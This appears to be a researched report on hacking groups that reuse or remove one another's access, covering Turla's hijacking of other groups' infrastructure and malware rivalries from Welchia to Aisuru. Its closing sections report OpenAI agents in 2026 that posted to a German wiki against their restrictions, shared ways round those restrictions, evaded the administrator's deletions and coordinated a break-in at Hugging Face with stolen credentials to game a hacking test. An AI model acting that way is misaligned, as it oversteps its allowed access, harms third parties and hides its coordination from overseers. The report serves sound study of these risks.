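- It searched for a web shell that the Iranians had left on hacked servers, and used the copies it found to get in.

A log file from one victim shows that Turla checked more than 3,500 internet addresses for the shell. The search covered at least 35 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to NSA (2019). The shell accepted only commands encrypted with the right key, which Turla had.

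The two agencies concluded that the people behind Neuron and Nautilus were "almost certainly not aware" of Turla's use of them. On some machines, someone using an address associated with Iranian hackers installed a program, and someone using an address associated with Turla later connected to the same copy. A sale or a gift could also explain this, but a willing partner could have told Turla where the shells were, and Turla had to search for them.

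Four months earlier, Symantec had described one such attack, on a target in the Middle East. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* describes the case as probably the first publicly known instance of one government's hackers taking over another's servers to reach more victims.

### Andromeda's expired domains

Turla's next known source of victims was an apparently abandoned criminal botnet built with Andromeda, a malware family common in the early 2010s. One version of Andromeda, dating from 2013 or earlier, spreads on infected USB sticks and was still infecting new machines almost a decade later. Those machines kept trying to contact expired command-and-control domains. The Hacker News (2023) reports that the security company Mandiant found that a group it suspected was Turla had re-registered at least three of these domains and was using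 them.

The group collected information about the machines that made contact and decided which ones to investigate further. In September 2022 it sent selected victims in Ukraine KopiLuwak, a program that surveys a machine, and then a back door called QuietCanary.

According to CyberScoop, the case began when someone put an infected USB stick into a Ukrainian computer in December 2021. Security Solutions Media dates the domains' registration to January 2022. If both dates are right, the computer was infected before Turla was involved with Andromeda, and Turla did not need to plant the stick.

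Most of the expired domains that watchTowr Labs bought only revealed the locations of web shells. Andromeda's domains were more useful because their owner could send commands to infected machines. Turla needed no help from Andromeda's operators, and nothing suggests that the operators knew. Anyone else could have registered the domains first. In a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, Mandiant warned that other attackers could use the same method.

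Mandiant was cautious about naming Turla. It gave the activity a temporary label, UNC4210, and noted that some of it differed from Turla's earlier operations. MITRE's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, likewise describes several of the tools and tactics only as consistent with Turla's. Google, which owns Mandiant, has since become more definite, and *STOCKSTAY Another Day* (Jones, 2026) lists the hijacking of old criminal botnets among Turla's methods.

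### The takeover of Storm-0156

Storm-0156 is Microsoft's name for an espionage group in Pakistan that mainly targets Afghanistan and India. The group was still active when Turla began using its servers. Microsoft first saw this in November 2022, while Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the telecommunications company Lumen, dates Turla's first access to December. Neither company knows how Turla got in.

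Black Lotus Labs was already monitoring Storm-0156 when it noticed that 11 of the group's servers were communicating with the same three rented machines. Microsoft confirmed that Turla was using those machines. By late 2024, Black Lotus Labs had counted 33 Storm-0156 servers that Turla had entered, but two addresses appear twice in its lists, so the correct number may be 31.

Turla also reached the Pakistani operators' own computers. On May 4, 2023, an internet address in Pakistan was connected to a known Storm-0156 server for several hours. For about two hours that morning, the address also communicated with a Turla server that controlled infected machines. Black Lotus Labs took this as strong evidence that Turla had infected an operator's computer, probably through the servers he used. Turla could then have collected passwords, tools and stolen documents from that computer.

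Hackers' own computers may be easier to break into than the computers they target. Black Lotus Labs points out that hackers can't safely run modern security software, because it may report their unpublished tools to its maker. They also routinely delete records of their activity, which makes another intruder harder to notice.

In Afghanistan, Turla used Storm-0156's back doors to install its own malware on government machines, including some at the foreign ministry and the intelligence directorate. In India, it mostly accessed the servers where Storm-0156 kept files stolen from military and defence-related institutions. Microsoft saw only one case in which Turla used a Storm-0156 back door to put its malware on a computer in India, and Black Lotus Labs saw none.

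Microsoft suggests that Russian leaders may have had political reasons to be more cautious in India, or that different parts of the FSB may be responsible for the two countries. It also says it may have missed some of the Indian infections.

Neither company found any sign that Storm-0156 had agreed to this, and Turla's presence on Storm-0156 operators' computers makes an agreement very unlikely. In some cases Storm-0156 started using a server at about the time Turla installed tools there. The two groups might have coordinated this, but Turla could also have done it alone if it was already watching the operators.

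### Were the Amadey infections bought or stolen?

In March and April 2024, Turla used Amadey, the rented loader, to reach devices connected with the Ukrainian military. Criminals had typically used these infections to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft describes how Turla sorted through them:

1. Amadey downloaded a script that contacted Turla's own server.
2. On machines of further interest, Turla ran a program that reported details such as the files and security settings.
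3. If the machine still looked valuable, Turla installed a back door called Tavdig, and used that to install a more capable one, Kazuar.

Turla was particularly interested in machines connected through Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukrainian front-line units commonly use. It also appears to have checked whether Microsoft's antivirus program had detected Amadey.

Microsoft does not know how Turla got access to the infections. Turla may have paid to use Amadey, or secretly entered the control panels of someone who had. The script contained the address of a separate Turla server, which Microsoft thought could mean that Turla did not directly control the server that controlled Amadey. That would fit Turla either paying an Amadey user for installations or breaking in and getting only limited access.

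Later accounts can make this sound more certain than it is. ESET, citing Microsoft's reports, wrote in September 2025 that Turla had "hijacked" Amadey. Microsoft also sometimes wrote that Turla was "commandeering" the infections, but its conclusions left both possibilities open.

If Turla paid, this was paid delivery, and the seller had a reason to keep supplying machines even if he didn't know his customer was an intelligence service. If Turla broke in, the criminals gained nothing and could have shut it out once they noticed.

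Microsoft was similarly unsure about an infection from January 2024. A Ukrainian military device had a back door belonging to Storm-1837, a group based in Russia that targets Ukrainian drone pilots. Turla's malware arrived soon after that back door ran. Microsoft did not see the back door download the malware, but thought the timing made this likely. Microsoft also could not explain how Turla had gained control of the back door.

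### Gamaredon's apparent cooperation

ESET's September 2025 report describes a case in which another group, Gamaredon, may have given Turla access willingly. Gamaredon mostly attacks Ukrainian government institutions. According to Ukraine's security service, it is also part of the FSB, but belongs to Center 18 rather than Center 16.

In February 2025, ESET found both Turla's and Gamaredon's malware on four machines in Ukraine. On one of them, a Gamaredon tool started Kazuar, which ESET believes only Turla uses. Kazuar had already been on that machine for about two weeks and may have stopped working. Gamaredon tools later installed Kazuar on one machine in April and two in June.

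ESET thought it very likely that Gamaredon had given Turla access. It considered two other explanations unlikely:

- Turla might have broken into Gamaredon's systems. One Gamaredon tool took its orders from a web page and contained a token that let anyone who had it edit that page. ESET could not fully rule this out, but Turla would have had to reproduce Gamaredon's entire method.
- Gamaredon might have had its own copy of Kazuar. ESET doubted that such a conspicuous group would have used it so sparingly.

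The technical evidence clearly shows that Gamaredon's tools delivered Kazuar, but it is much weaker evidence that Gamaredon's operators agreed to this. If the tools had belonged to the Pakistani group, analysts would probably have suspected another theft. ESET's "high confidence" in cooperation therefore depends partly on the groups' shared employer, the FSB. ESET also cites two precedents, which are a joint espionage campaign that the two FSB centers apparently ran in 2018 and ESET's own 2020 finding that Gamaredon had given another group, InvisiMole, access to Gamaredon's victims.

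| Whose access Turla used | How Turla probably got it | Did the first group know? |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian hackers, probably APT34 | Broke into their systems | Almost certainly not |
| Andromeda's former operators | Registered their expired domains | No sign that they did |
| Storm-0156 | Broke into its servers by an unknown route | Very unlikely |
| Criminals using Amadey | Bought or stole it | They knew of a customer if Turla paid |
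| Gamaredon | Received it from Gamaredon | Very likely |

### What Turla gained

Turla could let other groups do the slow work of infecting machines and then choose which of those machines to use. According to ESET, Gamaredon had compromised hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines. Over 18 months, ESET detected Turla on only seven machines in Ukraine. That count includes only what ESET's own software could detect, but the difference suggests that Turla wanted very few of the machines available to it.

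Turla could sometimes copy stolen documents from the Pakistani group Storm-0156, without using the victim's machine or exposing its own tools on the victim's network.

Using other groups' access also helped Turla hide its involvement. An investigator who found a Storm-0156 back door on an Afghan government computer would naturally suspect a group in Pakistan. Turla gave some of its files nearly the same names as Storm-0156's and started them through the same legitimate Windows program. Microsoft thought this might be deliberate imitation. In the Ukrainian case, Mandiant suspected that defenders with many alerts to check would be more likely to ignore malware as old as Andromeda.

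This evidence doesn't show that Turla needed the other groups, and their help was probably what ecologists call facultative, meaning useful but not essential. Microsoft reports that Turla more commonly breaks in by itself. In early 2025, for example, it used a phishing email that appeared to come from a defence training academy, according to Jones. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many installations Turla would have lost without the other groups' access.

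### The risks of borrowed access

An infection can disappear before a second group uses it. In August 2024, Turla installed its malware through an infection that Storm-0156 had established in March. If the victim had cleaned the machine in between, Turla would have had to find another way in. Once Turla had installed its own back door, it no longer needed Storm-0156's.

A partner can also help restore lost access, which Turla probably could not have asked Storm-0156 to do. SentinelOne's *Gamaredon x Turla*, a summary of a talk by ESET's researchers, describes Gamaredon's tools restoring Turla's access after Turla seemed to have lost it.

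The first group also chooses the victims, so their machines may not hold the information Turla wants. And if that group is careless, defenders who detect its malware can find Turla too. *Sheep Dipped* (Adamitis, 2025) describes how this happened at Black Lotus Labs. An investigation of an attack on a power company led the lab's researchers to the Pakistani group's network, and they discovered Turla while monitoring that network.

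Microsoft thinks the method's benefits could lead more attackers to adopt it. It considers the method less useful against well-defended networks, where security staff are likely to detect several intruders and remove them all. For a victim with weaker defences, a common criminal infection such as Amadey may be the only warning that a foreign intelligence service has also used that infection.

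## Malware that removes its rivals

Turla benefited from infections that other groups had already made. Many malware developers instead build their programs to remove any rival they find, or to close the opening they used to get in. Deadhat needed Mydoom's back door to get onto a machine before removing Mydoom, but most such programs can get in by themselves, so they lose nothing by removing a rival.

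### Welchia and Netsky

In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, thought Welchia was a misguided attempt to do good. Both worms needed unpatched machines, and once Welchia had patched one, neither Blaster nor any later worm that relied on the same flaw could infect it.

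The owners of those machines may not have been better off. Welchia looked for new victims by sending test messages across the network, so many that other traffic slowed down. Pearson (2003), in *Urgent*, passed on reports of serious problems at universities, some of which temporarily blocked all messages of that type. A Symantec manager quoted by ITWeb complained that Welchia was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

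In early 2004, three new versions of Netsky, a worm that spread by email, were deleting the worms Bagle and Mydoom from infected computers, according to The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004). Bagle's authors had released nine versions in less than a week, and Mydoom's authors had released one that Netsky did not disable. In one version of Bagle, its authors hid a message telling Netsky's author "dont ruine our bussiness", which eWeek quoted. They apparently earned money from the infected computers they were losing to Netsky.

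Netsky's author may not have wanted the computers for himself. DW's *Sasser Creator Charged with Computer Sabotage* (2004) reports that Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, told officials he had intended Netsky to remove Mydoom and Bagle automatically. He later modified Netsky to create Sasser, a worm that disrupted tens of thousands of computers. His statement is better evidence of his motive than an insult in a rival's code, but as a suspect he had good reason to describe his worm as a cleaning tool.

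According to Krebs on Security (2010), the rivalry substantially increased the number of threats that both sides produced.

### SpyEye's offer to remove Zeus

Zeus, which appeared as Zbot in the pay-per-install study, was a kit that criminals used to build programs for stealing bank passwords. In early 2010 the developer of SpyEye, a newer kit, added an option called "Kill Zeus". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SpyEye continues battle of the botnets*, customers could turn it on when building a copy of SpyEye, and that copy would supposedly delete Zeus from any machine it infected. Symantec had not yet verified that the option worked.

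IT Business reported that removing Zeus would give SpyEye's user exclusive access to the victim's usernames and passwords. Otherwise, the Zeus user could use the same password to empty the victim's account first, leaving no money for the SpyEye user, and the victim might then change the password.

The two developers were competing for customers as well as machines, so "Kill Zeus" may have been partly a selling point. Their rivalry was short. In October 2010, Krebs on Security reported that they planned to stop developing Zeus and combine the two kits, and early versions of the hybrid appeared about three months later.

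### Mirai closes the door

Mirai began to spread in August 2016 among home devices such as security cameras, video recorders and routers. It got in by trying common factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood websites and game servers with traffic, an attack known as distributed denial of service (DDoS).

Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed Mirai for seven months and analysed more than 1,000 samples for *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. Once on a device, Mirai shut down the remote-login programs it had used to enter and any competing malware, including other versions of Mirai. Sinanovic and Mrdovic (2017) studied its code and found that it also occupied the network ports the login programs had used, so that those programs could not restart, and kept searching the device's memory for similar malware.

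Rival botnets competed for the device's internet connection. Antonakakis and colleagues inferred from Mirai's slow scanning that most of the infected devices had weak processors or slow connections, so two botnets on one device would have had little capacity to share.

Rivals that needed the same login could not infect a device that Mirai held, so b = 0 for them in the formula R = (1 − c)a + cb. If a = 0.8 and Mirai holds 5% of machines (c = 0.05), a rival's R falls from 0.8 to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. This rival was already dying out, and Mirai makes it die out slightly faster. A rival with a = 1.5 would keep spreading until Mirai held more than a third of all machines.

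That calculation assumes that Mirai's devices are no weaker than others, but competing botnets usually look for the same weak devices. Suppose only 10% of machines have a factory-set password and Mirai holds half of them. Mirai still holds 5% of all machines, but the rival has lost half its possible victims, so its R falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

Mirai could grow without removing rival malware. Antonakakis and colleagues first saw Mirai's ability to remove rivals in a sample from September 29, 2016, when it had already infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Mirai's author published the source code the next day, and other criminals used it to start their own botnets. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Since the published code included functions for removing rivals, most of the new operators could remove one another's malware, so the ability gave none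 of them much advantage.

Mirai operators also attacked each other's servers. Of the 484 control-server addresses that issued attack commands, 47 were also targets of Mirai attacks. But the largest jump in infections, to a peak of 600,000 in late November, came after some operators began to exploit a flaw in home routers. Operators gained more by infecting new devices than by taking infected ones from each other.

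Mirai also kept rivals out only until the device restarted. Restarting removed Mirai and reopened the login, and if the owner had not changed the password, the next botnet to find the device could infect it.

### Pacha and Rocke

Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers want as much processor time as they can get, and two mining programs on the same server slow each other down. In 2019 the security company Intezer found that one mining gang, Pacha Group, was trying to remove the programs of a rival, Rocke Group, from cloud servers. Intezer's *Technical Analysis* bases this on two lists in Pacha's malware, one of programs to shut down and one of internet addresses, some of which Intezer connected with Rocke Group.

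These lists are good evidence of what Pacha's developers intended, but they do not show how many servers Rocke lost. Rocke was still widespread. Unit 42 examined network records from December 2018 to mid-June 2019 and found that 28.1% of the cloud environments it surveyed had connected to at least one of Rocke's known control domains. Because this is a single figure for the whole period, it does not show whether Rocke was losing servers to Pacha.

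CERT-EU's *Hacking groups compete for cryptojacking cloud-based infrastructure* (2019) describes the two groups as waging war on each other, but its summary mentions only one of them removing rival miners. Intezer's lists also show only Pacha's side.

### Aisuru takes over Rapper Bot's devices

Mirai's successors have continued to compete for home devices. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running a DDoS botnet, which Krebs on Security identifies as Rapper Bot. McMillan (2025), in *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces*, reports that the FBI's action freed as many as 95,000 devices, and that such devices can often belong to only one botnet at a time. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, told him that other criminals rushed to take them. The operators of the Aisuru botnet got more than a quarter.

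Aisuru grew when Rapper Bot lost its devices, as one would expect if Rapper Bot had been keeping it out. Facilitation predicts the opposite result in a removal test like this one. The FBI had taken the devices from one criminal without fixing the weaknesses that let him in.

Rapper Bot's former devices still account for only a small part of Aisuru's size. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000, which would be about 8% of the estimated 300,000 devices that Krebs on Security (2025) reported were behind Aisuru's attacks by October. Aisuru might eventually have infected some of Rapper Bot's devices anyway. Krebs also wrote that Aisuru had outcompeted virtually all other botnets made up of home devices.

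Aisuru's attacks grew too. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) describes one on October 31 that peaked at 29.7 terabits per second, the largest of its type the company had recorded that year. But by then Aisuru also included rented cloud servers and business security equipment, so the size of its attacks is a poor measure of how many home devices it had taken from rivals.

In October 2025 Aisuru was also the starting point for Kimwolf, a variant that could reach devices shielded from the internet by a home network. In January 2026 the security company Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf exploited. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several new botnets then copied its method and competed with it for the same devices.

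In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had infected more than three million devices. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes Aisuru's operators scrambling to recover afterwards. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that at almost the same time, the network company Nokia was documenting a new Mirai variant that was already competing for home devices. None of these accounts includes a count like Menscher's, so it is unclear how many of the three million devices rivals took over.

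Malware that researchers described in the following months also removed competitors:

- xlabs_v1, a Mirai variant that infects Android television boxes and similar devices, ends competing programs to get the full upload speed for its own attacks. The Hacker News' *Mirai-Based xlabs_v1 Botnet Exploits ADB to Hijack IoT Devices for DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that it also measures each device's connection, probably so that its operator can charge customers more for faster ones.
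- C0XMO infects routers and is a variant of Gafgyt, the family from which Mirai developed. Fortinet's analysis, published in Japanese as ASCII.jp's *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026), lists ending competing programs as one of four steps it takes when it first runs.
- TuxBot contains code from both Mirai and Aisuru, and its developer wrote parts of it with a language model. The Hacker News' *TuxBot v3 Evolution Shows Signs of LLM-Assisted IoT Botnet Development* (2026) lists a component for ending competing programs, but also reports that several functions in the samples did not work.

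TuxBot's developer benefited from the work of Mirai's and Aisuru's authors, but he designed his program to remove any competitors it found. One malware family can therefore help developers build another, even if the two compete on infected devices.

### When rivals evict and when they share

These cases show that one infection does not necessarily help the next. How much malware removes its rivals is unclear from them, because security companies tend to point out the programs that do. Whether a criminal gains by removing another program depends largely on what he wants from the machine.

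| What the criminal wants | What happens if two programs share the machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Each mines more slowly | Pacha and Rocke |
| Upload speed | Each can send less traffic | Mirai and its variants |
| Money in a bank account | One thief may empty it before the other | SpyEye and Zeus |
| Passwords to sell | Both can copy them, though the second copy may be worth less | StealC and RedLine |
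| Secret documents | Both can copy them | Turla and Storm-0156 |

A DDoS botnet earns money only while it keeps its devices, so its operator always needs them. StealC can delete itself after stealing data, which helps explain why it sometimes installed its rival RedLine, whereas Mirai would have removed a competing botnet.

A rival may also try to take the machine for itself. An operator willing to share a camera with another botnet could still lose it if the other botnet's program shuts down competing programs and closes the ports. Once some botnets do this, the rest have a reason to do it first. Programs that only copy data have less reason to remove rivals, because they lose little if a rival removes them after they have sent off the passwords.

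The risk of discovery can also give malware a reason to remove its rivals. Intezer's *War on the Cloud* notes that mining programs use enough of a server's resources to disrupt a business. A second miner would make the slowdown more obvious, and an administrator who investigated it might remove both. The old pay-per-install services accepted a similar risk because they could charge for each program they installed.

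Selling access can make sharing worthwhile even for an operator who removes rivals. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that the operators of the botnets in the March action sold access to other criminals. In October 2025, Krebs on Security reported that Aisuru's operators were also renting hundreds of thousands of devices to proxy services, which pass a customer's internet traffic through someone else's connection to hide where it comes from. An operator has good reason to keep other botnets out but let many customers in. A rival on the same device would use up bandwidth without paying, whereas the operator can charge customers and limit how much they use.

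## AI agents that shared a wiki and a package server in 2026

In the earlier cases, the people who wrote the malware decided in advance whether it would install, use or remove other programs. In 2026, investigators described two incidents in which AI models helped one another in ways nobody had planned. The models were running as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a terminal or web access. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but many of them found places to leave information for others, including a German wiki and one of OpenAI's own servers.

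Some of this help worked like the leftover access in the malware cases. If an agent posted an answer or a password, another could use it even after the first had stopped running. Other help required both agents to be running, because one had to ask and the other had to reply or agree to do something.

### From lists of links to shared answers

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DseWiki. DseWiki, short for Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki, is a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit. It had been almost abandoned, with only 20 edits in the previous decade.

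The agents answered questions by searching the web, usually five in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for the next. It could do research during the break but did not know what the next question would be. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent with little time could use a posted answer instead of searching.

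OpenAI had intended the agents to read websites but not write to them. The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on May 11 and first succeeded on May 24, on DseWiki. Their early posts were lists of links useful for their tasks. Even if an agent wrote such a list for its own use, another agent with the same question could have benefited from it.

On June 16, agents began posting messages to one another, asking for answers and pooling their results. Over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, roughly three-quarters of all the agent edits on DseWiki. They used more than 3,700 names, although one agent could have used several.

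Agents continued to leave material that anyone could use without replying. One stored parts of a large dataset about American universities across several wiki pages. The material also included ways around the agents' restrictions. On June 20 an agent posted one such method, and 14 minutes later another agent wrote that it had used it successfully. The investigators could not check this claim because they could see what the agents wrote on the wiki but not what they did elsewhere.

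The wiki's administrator deleted the agents' pages, but they wrote new ones faster than he could remove them, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* (in German). On June 19 one agent noticed the order in which he was deleting pages and made a backup where he would reach it late. The edits stopped abruptly on June 22, the day after someone using an internet address linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened.

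Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used DseWiki for roughly two months, but the investigators' dates span less than six weeks, from May 24 to a few last edits on July 1 and 2.

### OpenAI's response and the other sites

OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without making the incident public, according to Reuters sources cited in Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*. After the investigators published their report in September, OpenAI confirmed on X that the agents were its own. dpa-AFX reports that the company did not comment on the details but announced a new policy for disclosing incidents that fall short of a conventional cyberattack. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately withheld information from Congress.

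On September 9, Reuters reported that six sets of investigators had found OpenAI's agents communicating on more than 10 other, previously undisclosed websites, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026).

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. Its report, *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), describes edits that the foundation attributes to OpenAI's agents, almost all of them tests in practice areas. Some agents also wrote notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but the foundation found no evidence that these notes led to coordination. A note helps another agent only if that agent finds it and has a use for it, and many agents on DseWiki were working on the same questions.

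The agents also made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's sites, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with the Wikimedia Foundation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

All the agents these investigators identified appear to have come from OpenAI. This is weak evidence that other developers' agents were absent, because at least some of the investigators, including the Wikimedia Foundation, focused on OpenAI's agents.

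Agents belonging to different people also meet on sites meant for them. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes Moltbook, a message board that became popular in February 2026, where AI agents discuss technical subjects such as software bugs. The article also describes an online chat among 14 agents whose owners were having dinner together. The organiser limited the chat to 30 minutes and banned links, partly because she worried that the agents might band together to do harm. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents had permission to talk to one another.

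### A message board on OpenAI's package server

The second incident led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

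On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began a series of runs of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of these tasks are unintentionally impossible, which means an agent could pass them only by cheating.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, but they all installed software from the same package server. Wijk and colleagues explain that the server did not separate its users' activity, so an agent could see signs that others were using it. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for ideas on the server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the server as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages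 and files.

These agents could not have learned about the board from earlier agents' messages on the server. Agents had also used the server to communicate in June, and their heavy use caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI replaced the server with a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the old messages. The new server still let agents leave messages, so new agents were communicating by the afternoon of July 8. The models may have learned to look for places to leave messages, though. OpenAI has said that its agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the training affected the models.

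### One login and hundreds of agents

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore searched data stored at Hugging Face for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI did not check the agents' work this way, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

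The attack grew out of a series of posts:

1. On July 9, the agent that had started the message board asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face.
2. The next day, an agent called 38148c took up the request, found working login details exposed on the internet and posted them.
3. Early on July 11, the same agent found a weakness that exposed files on a Hugging Face server.
4. Another agent, CURRENT, reproduced the result and posted its version.
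5. A third agent, MARB051, posted an alert and created a place on the board for organising the attack.

Hundreds of agents joined over the next few hours, raising the share of the board's active agents taking part from about 20% to more than 90%. About 700 took part in all. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the others spread further into the company's systems.

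The login details and CURRENT's version of the attack would have worked just as well if the agents that posted them had already stopped running. In that respect they resembled a web shell that a stranger finds. But 38148c helped other agents deliberately, by posting the login for them in answer to a request, while Code Red II's author presumably did not leave a back door to help Nimda's author. The agents that used the login did not have to contact 38148c.

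Most agents probably did not need anyone to tell them to join. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
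| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, a posted discovery and a shared interest in the scorer were enough to bring in most of the agents, and only about a quarter were following an assignment or taking on part of a shared job.

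### What took agreement

Other help required more than posts. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as its founder asked for the founder's notes. The founder had little time left to run and the newcomer had plenty, so the founder sent it a file of findings. The newcomer then gave other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to the newcomer.

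Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their chance of passing the test. Agents that were nearly out of time had less to lose, so others tried to recruit them. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent's score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently went ahead.

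The agents also asked one another for permission. The agent that had posted the stolen login details got access to an email account and asked whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. 38148c objected that this would deceive a real person, and the agent did not send the email. But another agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

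Of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not parts of files, about 25,000 were addressed to particular agents. This gives a rough idea of how much of the board's traffic was direct conversation, although others could also read and use these messages.

The board's personal mailboxes show how hard it can be to tell copying from coincidence. On July 9 an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later a second agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. Later an agent looked at another's mailbox, noted in its reasoning that this was a new convention and made its own. Someone who saw only the mailboxes might have concluded that the idea spread from the first one. Two malware families on the same server present the same problem.

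After July 13, other agents found the board and copied a method that earlier agents had developed to prove who wrote a message. Wijk and colleagues did not examine these later agents because OpenAI had limited the investigation to events up to that date. If the earlier agents had stopped running by then, they helped the later ones without any contact between them.

It is unclear how much the attack depended on its coordinators. Around 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at the same time, including JAN183411 and the other main coordinators. Activity had fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. Losing the coordinators may have caused this decline, but so may losing many ordinary participants at the same time. The agents had also found nothing useful about the scorer, which gave those still active less reason to continue.

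The agents had more in common than most criminals who use the same server. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single OpenAI research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, though a few may have used other models. Copies of the same model with similar tasks are likely to look for help in the same places and to understand one another's notes. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations. That training could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers.

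### Evidence that OpenAI controlled

Anyone can check most of the evidence from DseWiki, because the wiki kept a public record of its edits and Von Arx and colleagues published a copy with personal details removed. But the edits do not show how the agents reasoned, and only OpenAI has records of their reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for access to the agents' reasoning. They spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. To check whether important agents were missing, they took 100 messages from the board and looked in the records for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

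OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators write that, except where they noted otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. They had to rely for much of this work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

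Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions in writing the report, but they stand by its conclusions. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, was more critical, saying that outside investigators had received only limited access to OpenAI's systems, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* (in Macedonian).

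### One group of agents or two?

Some accounts treat the two incidents as one. The summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is labelled as AI-generated. It describes thousands of agents taking over DseWiki and adds that "the agents also attacked Hugging Face's platform". Von Arx and colleagues think the agents on the wiki were probably a separate group.

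| | DseWiki | Package server |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity | May 24 to June 22 | July 8 to 13 |
| Task | Timed questions about information on the web | Tests of hacking ability |
| Posts found | About 18,000, including some on related sites | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Help that needed only a reader | Links, answers, parts of a dataset | Login details, a reproduced weakness |
| Help that needed a response | Requests for answers | Assignments, joint experiments, requests for permission |

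The different tasks and the gap of about two weeks fit this view, but the dates alone do not prove it. OpenAI's agents had started communicating on the company's internal systems on May 12, before anyone wrote on DseWiki, so some agents could in principle have used both. OpenAI has the records that would show whether they did.

If the groups were separate, agents found ways to share information in at least two settings, so the July message board was not an isolated case. But both groups came from the same developer and may have had similar training, so they are weak evidence about what unconnected AI systems would do.

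## Could AI systems help one another without coordinating?

One rogue AI system might make it easier for another to survive or spread, even if the two had different developers and different aims, exchanged no messages and made no agreement. The agents that shared a wiki and a package server are poor evidence on whether this would happen, since they had the same developer and often asked one another for help.

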